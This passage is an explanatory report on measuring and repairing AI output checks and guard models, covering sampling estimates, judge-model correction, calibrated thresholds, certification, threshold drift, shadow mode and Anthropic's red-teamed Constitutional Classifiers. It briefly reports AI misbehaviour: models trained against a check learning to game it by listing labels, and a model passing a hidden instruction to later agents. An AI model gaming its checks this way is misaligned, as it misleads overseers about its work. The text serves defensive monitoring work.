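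The minimum makes the estimate fair but not precise. Even if a sample of 1,000 low-scoring outputs contains no misses, that group could still contain up to about 2,900. Weighted sampling is therefore best at measuring the errors that the check almost avoided. To find errors that the check made confidently, the operator can also sample heavily from outputs that users complained about or that a check that uses different information flagged.

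### Correcting for imperfect labels

When misses are rare, wrong labels can outnumber them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of content. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable items as violations, about half of the measured violations are false. In the running example, the same labeller would mark about 985 good outputs as misses each day, alongside at most 250 real ones. A second person should therefore check every passed output that the first labels as bad, which is little work because there are few. Overlooked bad outputs distort the estimate less, since a labeller who overlooks 10% of them lowers the count by 10%.

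Operators often use a judge model to label more outputs than people could. If they know the judge's error rates, they can correct the total. Let θ be the true share of bad outputs, s the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, f the share of good outputs that it flags, and p the share of all outputs that it flags. Then:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models. If a judge flags 6% of outputs, and tests show that it flags 80% of bad outputs and 3% of good ones, the corrected share of bad outputs is 3.9%. If it actually flags 4% of good outputs, the corrected share is 2.6%, so a small error in f can change the estimate substantially. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable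 when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between s and f, which is then small.

The same paper describes a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels instead:

estimate = share bad in the human-labelled sample + λ × (share the judge flags in the large sample − share it flags in the human-labelled sample)

Suppose people find 4% of 500 outputs bad, and the judge flags 5% of those 500 but 6% of 50,000 others. The labelled sample seems to contain a slightly smaller share of bad outputs than usual, so the method raises the estimate. With λ = 0.5, it adds half of the one-point difference, giving 4.5%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the judge is no better than guessing, λ is near zero and the judge's flags barely affect the estimate.

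No formula can replace the human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge reported no faults. A reported rate of 0% doesn't limit how high the true fault rate could be unless independent labels show what share of faults the judge catches.

The operator should also measure the judge's catch rate, s, on bad outputs that the check passed, because a judge often misses the same bad outputs as the check. If a judge never flags good outputs and catches 80% of all bad outputs, but only 40% of those that the check missed, a correction based on the 80% rate will give half the true number of misses. The operator should measure s again after switching to a new generator.

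### A threshold based on the costs of errors

Once an operator can estimate how likely an output is to be bad, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose an output has a probability q of being bad. Passing it has an expected cost of q × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_block, where c_block is the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when q × c_miss is greater than (1 − q) × c_block, which rearranges to:

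block when q > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, so the check should block even an output that is 98% likely to be good. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

Costs can also differ between outputs from the same system. If a false block costs the shop $1 in staff time, the shop should block a $20 refund when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 4.8%, and a $500 refund when the chance exceeds 0.2%.

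Human review adds a middle range between the outputs to pass and the outputs to block. Suppose a false block has a loss of 1, a miss 99 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. Passing an output has the lowest expected loss when its chance of being bad is below about 0.5%, and blocking has the lowest when that chance is above 50%. Outputs in between should go to the reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the range for review should be narrower.

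Operators who can't quantify the harm from errors can instead set a limit, such as blocking at most 1% of good outputs, and use the strictest threshold that stays within it. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) does this for an assistant that decides when to offer unrequested hints, and leaves the limit to whoever deploys the assistant.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

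The cost formula needs a probability, but a check's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are bad, so about 1% of the outputs scored 0.01 should be bad. One reason a score may not be calibrated is that it assumes the wrong base rate. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Even if the guard is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, when only 0.5% of outputs are bad, a reported probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.5%, and a true probability of 1% is reported as about 67%. An operator who set the threshold at 1% without adjusting for the base rate would block far too many outputs.

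The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N outputs into groups with similar scores and computes:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |average score − share that are bad|

Here n is the number of outputs in a group. Papers on guards often use a closely related version that compares the guard's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that are correct.

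A check with a low ECE can still be badly calibrated near its threshold. Suppose a check gives 9,000 outputs a score of 0.02, and 45 of them (0.5%) are bad. It gives another 1,000 outputs a score of 0.80, and 600 of those are bad. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 3.4%. But with a threshold of 0.01, the check would block all 10,000 outputs, including 8,955 good ones from the first group, whose real risk of 0.5% is below the threshold. Operators should therefore compare scores with observed frequencies near the threshold they intend to use.

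A model can rank outputs well and still be poorly calibrated. On average across the benchmarks that Lek and colleagues used, Qwen3Guard-8B was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 13.8%, compared with 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. Among the models that Talukder and Haque tested for timing hints, the best at ranking had an ECE of 30.4%, about seven times that of the best-calibrated model. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking, so a developer with labelled data should generally prefer the model that ranks better.

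A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the raw value behind each score by a constant chosen on labelled data. In the earlier Shieldstral example, a temperature of 2 would halve the difference between the values for "yes" and "no" and lower the score from 0.82 to 0.68. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature cut the ECE of a guard that returns only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. The guard's confidence also helped identify cases to send elsewhere. When the lowest-confidence half of the cases was set aside, the guard's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

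Temperature scaling cannot help when the scores contain too little information. In the same paper, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were 0 or 1. Almost every threshold between those values gives the same verdicts, so an operator can't accept a few more misses to get fewer false blocks. When false blocks were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful cases. An F1 score at the default threshold would not show this loss.

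An operator with enough labelled outputs can skip calibration by trying several thresholds and adding up the cost of the errors at each one. The operator must weight the good and bad outputs to match their shares in real traffic.

### Thresholds that fail on new material

A threshold chosen on one set of outputs can fail badly on another. Xiao set DonkeyRail's threshold separately for two models, using 192 legitimate email replies from each. At those thresholds, the classifier flagged none of these replies. Xiao then tested it on 192 new replies from each model, using new request templates and a different format for the source records.

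| Model that wrote the replies | Flagged when setting the threshold | Flagged on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.81%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |

These results probably arose because DonkeyRail measures how much text a reply shares with its sources. Half of the test tasks asked the model to quote a record or reuse a template, so the correct replies shared a lot of text. Chance in the first sample can't explain the results, because zero flags in 192 replies puts the flag rate below about 1.6% for tasks of the same kind. In an earlier round, the classifier flagged none of the new replies, which used the same templates as the old ones.

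Raising the threshold also sharply reduced detection. Of 19 replies in which GPT-6 Luna passed a hidden instruction on to later agents, DonkeyRail caught 11 at the default threshold and only 1 at the higher threshold.

Other detectors show the same problem. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. Setting the threshold on half of those prompts brought the rate on the other half back to about 5%. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) also aimed for 5% and found rates as high as 79% when it used a threshold from one dataset on another. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new dataset again solved the problem.

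Thresholds do not carry over between models either. When Talukder and Haque limited false alarms to 2%, the thresholds for six models ranged from 0.205 to 0.725. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 by 28 points. A team that replaces its guard with a newer version should therefore set the threshold again, even if both versions return a score between 0 and 1.

The new threshold should be based on recent outputs of the same system. Operators can collect these by running the check in shadow mode, where it records verdicts without acting on them. They can also find an upper bound on the false-block rate without labels. If nearly all outputs are good, a check that blocks 2% of everything can't be blocking much more than 2% of the good ones. There is no similar way to bound the miss rate without labels.

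### Certifying a threshold

Statistical risk control is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee about its error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) describes a simple version for an image classifier, and the same steps work for an output check. Suppose the bank wants at most 1% of the replies its chatbot sends to contain forbidden advice.

1. **Hold out data.** Staff label 2,000 random draft replies that nobody has used to train the check. Before looking at the labels, they fix five candidate thresholds.
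2. **Bound the error at each threshold.** For each candidate, they count the replies that would pass and the bad ones among them, and compute an upper bound on the true share. Five bounds have five chances to be wrong, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of error by five and compute each bound at 99% confidence.
3. **Choose among those that pass.** From the thresholds with a bound of at most 1%, they pick the one that lets the most replies through.
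4. **Certify none if none passes.** The bank then has no threshold that it can rely on, and has to send every reply to a person, improve the check or label more data.

| Threshold | Replies passed | Bad among them | Observed share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 1,400 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.20 | 1,700 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.40 | 1,850 | 12 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
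| 0.60 | 1,950 | 25 | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The bank would choose 0.20. At 0.40, the observed share is also below 1%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true share above 1%. If the target were 0.5%, no threshold would pass.

More labels allow a less cautious threshold. Gogulapati's test set a 5% target and used 1,000 labelled images. Using one common uncertainty score, the procedure accepted 84.8% of new images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. With 250 labelled images, the procedure could not certify any threshold for two of the five scores. Gogulapati tried 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each bound had to hold at 99.98% confidence. Testing fewer combinations would have made the bounds tighter.

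Other methods give up some certainty to pass more outputs. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of outputs passed at a threshold by the target share, subtracts one, and accepts the threshold if no more than that many are bad. At 0.40, the bank passes 1,850 replies, of which 12 are bad. The rule allows up to 17, so the bank would choose 0.40. But the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples, so more than 1% of the replies passed at the bank's particular threshold could still be bad. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of guarantee and suggests the stricter one when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough labelled data.

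A guarantee on one type of error doesn't limit the other. For example, a check that never blocks anything meets every limit on false blocks but misses every bad output. Schirmer and colleagues set limits on false alarms for two collections of model outputs. The thresholds caught nearly all harmful responses when they used scores from the Streaming Content Monitor on data like its training data. They caught less than 80% when they used scores from Llama Guard on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies.

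Some error targets can only be met by withholding many outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target for released outputs is a smaller share α, any method must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs. If 24% are wrong and the target is 10%, the system must withhold at least 15.6%, even with a score that identifies every error. Real scores are less accurate, so the system has to withhold more. An operator can estimate this minimum from a small labelled sample before spending money on a larger one.

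### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the labelled sample, as if the sample had been drawn at random from old and new outputs together. A new generator, a new kind of task or an attacker who learns what gets through can each break this assumption. The calculations behind the guarantees don't detect the change, and Xiao's thresholds looked just as good on the original tasks after they had stopped working on the new ones.

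When Kotte applied thresholds certified on one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The test was harsh, because at least 40% of the outputs in every new dataset were wrong, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of them to meet the target. *CARE* (2026) had better results with a check for omissions in medical summaries. Its thresholds met a 15% target in 19 of 20 moves between datasets, and the exception reached 15.5%. The thresholds had been well inside the target on the original data, which left room for some deterioration. Such a safety margin is sensible, but it means blocking or reviewing more outputs, and nobody can know in advance how large it needs to be.

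Related outputs can also break the guarantee, because they contain less information than the same number of independent ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes this point about fields that an AI agent fills in during a single task. Suppose the bank labels 1,000 replies, 20 from each of 50 conversations, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. Applying the formula for effective votes to each conversation gives a total equivalent to only about 208 independent replies. If none of the 1,000 is bad, the upper bound is about 1.4%, compared with 0.3% if they were all independent. Labelling one reply from each of 208 conversations would give the same precision with about a fifth of the work.

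The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole sample. A check that keeps bad replies below 1% overall could let through 10% in a language that few customers use. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* sets a separate threshold and error limit for each type of field, and combines high-risk types that have too few examples to certify alone. The bank could do the same for languages or products, but each group would need its own labelled sample. Certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes about 300 labelled replies per group, even if none of them are bad.

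## Repairing a check after it has failed

An operator who has measured a check's errors can start to reduce them. The same steps work for a schema, a guard model or a judge:

1. Collect misses and false blocks, along with everything the check received in each case.
2. Find the part that failed: the rule, the coverage, the detector, the threshold, the combination of checks or the fallback.
3. Change that part and leave the others alone.
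4. Test the changed check on unseen cases and on old failures.
5. Run it in shadow mode on live traffic.
6. Release it, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.
7. Measure again whenever the generator, the check or the use of the service changes.

Suppose a repair to the check in the running example raises the share of bad outputs it catches from 95% to 98% and halves its false-block rate.

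| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a day | 250 | 100 |
| False blocks a day | 9,950 | 4,975 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 32% | 50% |

At $20 per miss, the residual risk falls from $5,000 to $2,000 a day, provided the remaining misses are no worse on average than the old ones.

### Finding the part that failed

Retraining the detector after a miss does not help if the check never received the output. The system should therefore log the request, the output, any sources, the score, the threshold and the version of each component, so that staff can replay the case.

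| Finding | Part at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The check never received the output | Coverage | Add the check to that path |
| The check lacked the request or source it needed | Coverage | Supply the missing context |
| Two reviewers disagree on whether the output is bad | Rule | Clarify the rule and relabel similar cases |
| The score was just on the wrong side of the threshold | Threshold | Reset it on recent labelled outputs |
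| The score was far on the wrong side | Detector | Train on new examples or add a different kind of check |
| One check flagged the output, but the system passed it | Combination | Change how the system combines verdicts |
| The check timed out, and the output went through | Fallback | Fail closed or use a backup check |

It's best to work down the table, because a fault near the top can look like one further down. For example, a guard that isn't given the request will give confident but wrong scores, so it looks like a weak detector.

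### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models designed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

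The first version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, and the response classifier did not receive the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit this gap. Some replies, like the bank chatbot's "Yes, I would", are harmful only in light of the request.

The repair was an "exchange classifier", which judges the prompt first and then judges the response together with the prompt as the response is generated. Cunningham and colleagues found that their prompt classifier could do this without special training, so the main change was to its input. However, a larger model now had to read every response, so the checks needed about 50% more computation.

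To save compute, the researchers first ran a classifier that needs little of it and escalated only the exchanges it flagged to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it only escalates exchanges and does not refuse them. In the final version, it is a probe that reuses numbers Claude already computes while writing. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the system combined their scores. Combining them was more useful than combining the scores of two guard models because their errors overlapped less. But the guard model never receives an exchange that the probe passes, so the threshold for escalation has to be low.

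Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get past each version, a practice known as red-teaming. In the table, a failure is serious if a single method obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Share of real queries refused | Red-team queries | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
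| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The saving in computation is large and clear, though part of it came from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed.

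In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about 32%, from 0.073% of queries in Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design to 0.05% in the final version. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, a figure from the 2025 study of the original system. The final version refused slightly more queries than the cascade before it. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the guard models did, so scientists may get more than their share of the false blocks.

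The red-team results favour the new design, but the numbers of serious failures are small. If the final version were no safer than the separate classifiers, chance would still produce a result this good about 15% of the time. The three later versions together had eight serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the cascade, replacing half of the questions and giving the testers sample questions with marking criteria, which probably made failures easier to find.

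No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. No tester in the paid programme found one against the cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing turns up such a method therefore depends partly on who does it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound, so tests should cover the whole system.

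### Programs that a model revises from their errors

A language model can also do part of the repair. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe a method that starts with a collection of labelled outputs and searches for a small set of Python programs that separates the good ones from the bad:

1. A language model writes up to three sets of short checking programs.
2. Software runs each set on the labelled outputs and gives it a priority score.
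3. The software takes the set with the highest priority and picks ten of its misses and ten of its false blocks at random.
4. A model reads the code and these errors, then lists the loopholes behind the misses, the conditions behind the false blocks, and any redundant checks.
5. In a second call, the model writes up to three revised sets.
6. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 5, the software returns the set with the best F1, or the smallest of several with similar scores.

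The priority score balances several aims:

priority = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of programs + γ × feasibility

Exploration favours sets that the search has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if a set gives the right verdict on more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. The feasibility term steers the search away from checks that reject everything, a common fault in the model-written verifiers described earlier. The constants α, β and γ determine how much each aim counts.

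Pezeshkpour and Hruschka revised the programs using outputs from GPT-4.1, then applied them unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the same tasks. The table shows F1 before and after the revisions.

| Task and model that wrote the programs | GPT-4.1's outputs | Gemini's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls, GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| Function calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
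| Instruction following, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 → 81.5 | 25.1 → 79.5 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |

In the first row, 20 rounds of revision added 55 points on the outputs used for the repair and none on another model's outputs. The programs had adapted to GPT-4.1's particular mistakes. The other rows are more encouraging, but both columns used the same tasks, so the results don't show how well the programs would work on new ones.

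The mathematics result may also be hard to reproduce in a deployed system. The best set for those problems requires the final answer to match a reference answer, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also had GPT-4.1 run the best programs on its own drafts. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on instruction following and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other three tasks. On competition mathematics, the gain was four more correct answers out of 60 problems. These results are probably optimistic too, because the programs had already adapted to labelled answers to the same tasks.

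### Testing a repair before release

A repaired check should pass tests on both old failures and unseen cases. The old failures show whether the repair has brought back a fault that an earlier repair removed. The unseen cases show whether the repair works beyond the examples that prompted it, so the developer should set some of the new failures aside before starting work.

The number of unseen bad outputs limits what the test can show. If the miss rate in the running example has fallen to 2%, the check will miss about six of 300 unseen bad outputs. Six misses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.9%, which is still better than the old 5%. With two misses in only 100 bad outputs, the true rate could be as high as 6.2%, so the test couldn't show that the repair had helped.

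According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the security company Sangfor releases a new version of its guard only if it reaches an F1 of at least 95 on the new kind of failure and its F1 drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier kind. Between April and June 2026, an automated process closed 14 of 15 gaps under this rule. The six repairs studied in detail each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

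The rule compares each version only with the one before, so a 4-point drop in each of six rounds would pass every time and add up to 24 points. This did not happen at Sangfor, where F1 on the first gap was 96.7 after the repair for it and 96.2 five repairs later. A developer could easily prevent such a decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier score.

Training only on difficult cases can add false blocks. When Sangfor's researchers trained the guard to recognise help with gambling, they tried using only new examples that the deployed version had misclassified or classified with low confidence. That guard caught 89.9% of the harmful cases and blocked 8.8% of the harmless ones. When they added some easy examples, mostly of the kind the deployed version already handled well, the guard caught 98.9% of the harmful cases and blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones.

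A repair can also pass its test without improving anything. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added small classifiers to a guard model to reverse verdicts that were probably wrong. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm appeared in the traffic. After each alarm, they retrained the classifiers and tested them on 300 separate labelled cases. A repair passed if, from their earlier levels, the share of bad outputs caught fell by no more than 5 percentage points and the false-block rate rose by no more than 5.

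In 79 of the 100 episodes, a repair passed the test within the labelling budget, but the repaired version caught more bad outputs than the unrepaired one in only 44 of those. The test measured whether the check was good enough, and some checks may have been good enough before the repair. The developer should therefore run the old version on the same cases and compare the results.

In one episode where these repairs failed, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the guard itself five times. The retrained versions caught, on average, 6.3 percentage points more of the bad outputs, but four of the five blocked more acceptable outputs than the limit allowed. The retraining would have passed a test that counted only missed bad outputs, even though it made the service worse for ordinary users.

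### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the old check still controls what users receive, while the new one runs on the same outputs and logs its results. Staff can concentrate on the outputs where the two checks disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their errors comes from the disagreements.

In the running example, the two checks would disagree on at least 5,125 outputs a day. If the new check made no errors that the old one avoided, it would block 150 bad outputs that the old one missed and release 4,975 good outputs that the old one blocked. Staff could read all the newly blocked outputs and a sample of the newly released ones. Reading these outputs would show how much the repair changed but would not reveal the 100 bad outputs that both checks missed.

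Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a procedure for moving a threshold out of shadow mode. ClinGuard is a framework for checking actions that an AI agent proposes in a hospital, such as sending a referral. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the check in shadow mode with a cautious threshold and record every verdict.
2. Collect a few hundred cases for each kind of task and each hospital unit.
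3. Have clinicians who did not write the procedure for that task judge a sample, with extra cases from near the threshold. Keep a record of their disagreements.
4. Have the person responsible for the task choose the threshold, weighing unnecessary alerts against misses, and write down the reason.
5. After a review, let the system act with a person's approval. If staff get too many false alarms, return the threshold to shadow mode.
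6. Repeat the process after any important change to the task, the policy or the model.

A rule must also pass three sets of test cases before it can block anything: cases it must block, cases it must allow, and cases where it must report insufficient information. Whenever the rule changes, staff rerun it on stored cases. They review everything it newly blocks, and a named person must approve everything it newly allows.

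Wu and colleagues have not tested the procedure in live care. In a trial on stored patient records, the framework approved none of 674 proposed actions, partly because the records lacked required forms. It is therefore unclear how often the framework would approve a sound action.

In shadow mode, users don't see the new check's verdicts, so they can't complain about them or rephrase their requests, and the fallback never runs. An operator can test these effects by releasing the new check to a small share of users first.

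### Measuring again after a model update

A check can fail without any change to its own code. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the language model that the probes read. In ten of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the running example, a similar rise would increase false blocks from 9,950 to about 150,000 a day.

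The usual accuracy measure did not reveal the problem. It measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and the update had shifted the scores but left their order almost intact, so the measure barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons.

In the nine comparisons from the first part of the study, Shire and Kim repaired the check simply by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. This brought the false-block rate back to about 1% without any new labels. The operator should also store labelled harmful cases to measure misses after each update. Anthropic's final design needs this precaution too, because its probe reads the internal state of the model it protects.

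### Training the generator against the check

Developers often use a check in training, rewarding the model whenever an output passes. The model then learns to produce whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Instead of stating a rule, many of the trained models listed the label of each example, and the check accepted this because it tested only the labels.

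Suppose the check accepts every correct output, and training changes the results as follows.

| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong but accepted | 10 | 35 |
| Rejected | 30 | 10 |

Fewer outputs are correct even though the pass rate rises from 70% to 90%. The miss rate rises from 25% to 78%, although nobody changed the check.

Moya and colleagues give the condition for this. Let p be the share of outputs that the check accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Correctness falls while acceptance rises when:

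p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

The left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted outputs being wrong, and the right side is the gain from accepting more outputs.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone. Two cases can have the same check and the same training process, even though every accepted output is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so the records don't differ systematically, and no program that reads only the record can tell the cases apart. More data from the same check doesn't help, so the developer needs correct labels from another source for at least some accepted outputs. In an experiment with a language model, a correction based on such labels reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

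A developer who rewrites a prompt until more outputs pass can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. It is safer to use one check for training or prompt changes and a different one for release, and to have people label a sample of accepted outputs throughout.

### When a narrower task works better

Reducing the number of bad outputs, or the harm each one can do, is sometimes easier than improving the detector. Suppose the service in the running example is the bank's chatbot, and questions about pension transfers make up 2% of its traffic but cause 60% of its bad outputs. If the bank sends these questions to staff, 2,000 bad outputs a day remain. The original check misses 5% of them, or 100, as many as the repaired check would miss on all the traffic. But staff then have to answer 20,000 questions a day, or the bank has to decline them.

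The bank needs a way to recognise these questions, but identifying a topic is usually easier than deciding whether a reply contains advice. If the bank failed to recognise a tenth of the questions, and those questions produced a tenth of the topic's bad outputs, the day's misses would rise only to about 115.

An error that the check misses does less harm if the system can't act on its output automatically. The shop's agent could prepare a refund and leave a member of staff to check and send it. Wu and colleagues propose that hospitals similarly keep high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

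These measures are better than another round of repair when bad outputs cluster in a topic that software can recognise, or when a single miss could do permanent harm. They also make sense when people can't agree on the rule, or when repairs keep failing. Sangfor's one unsuccessful automated repair involved a language with little training data. After two failed attempts, the company handed the problem to its security staff. An operator in that position could stop offering the service in that language until a new version of the check passes the release test.
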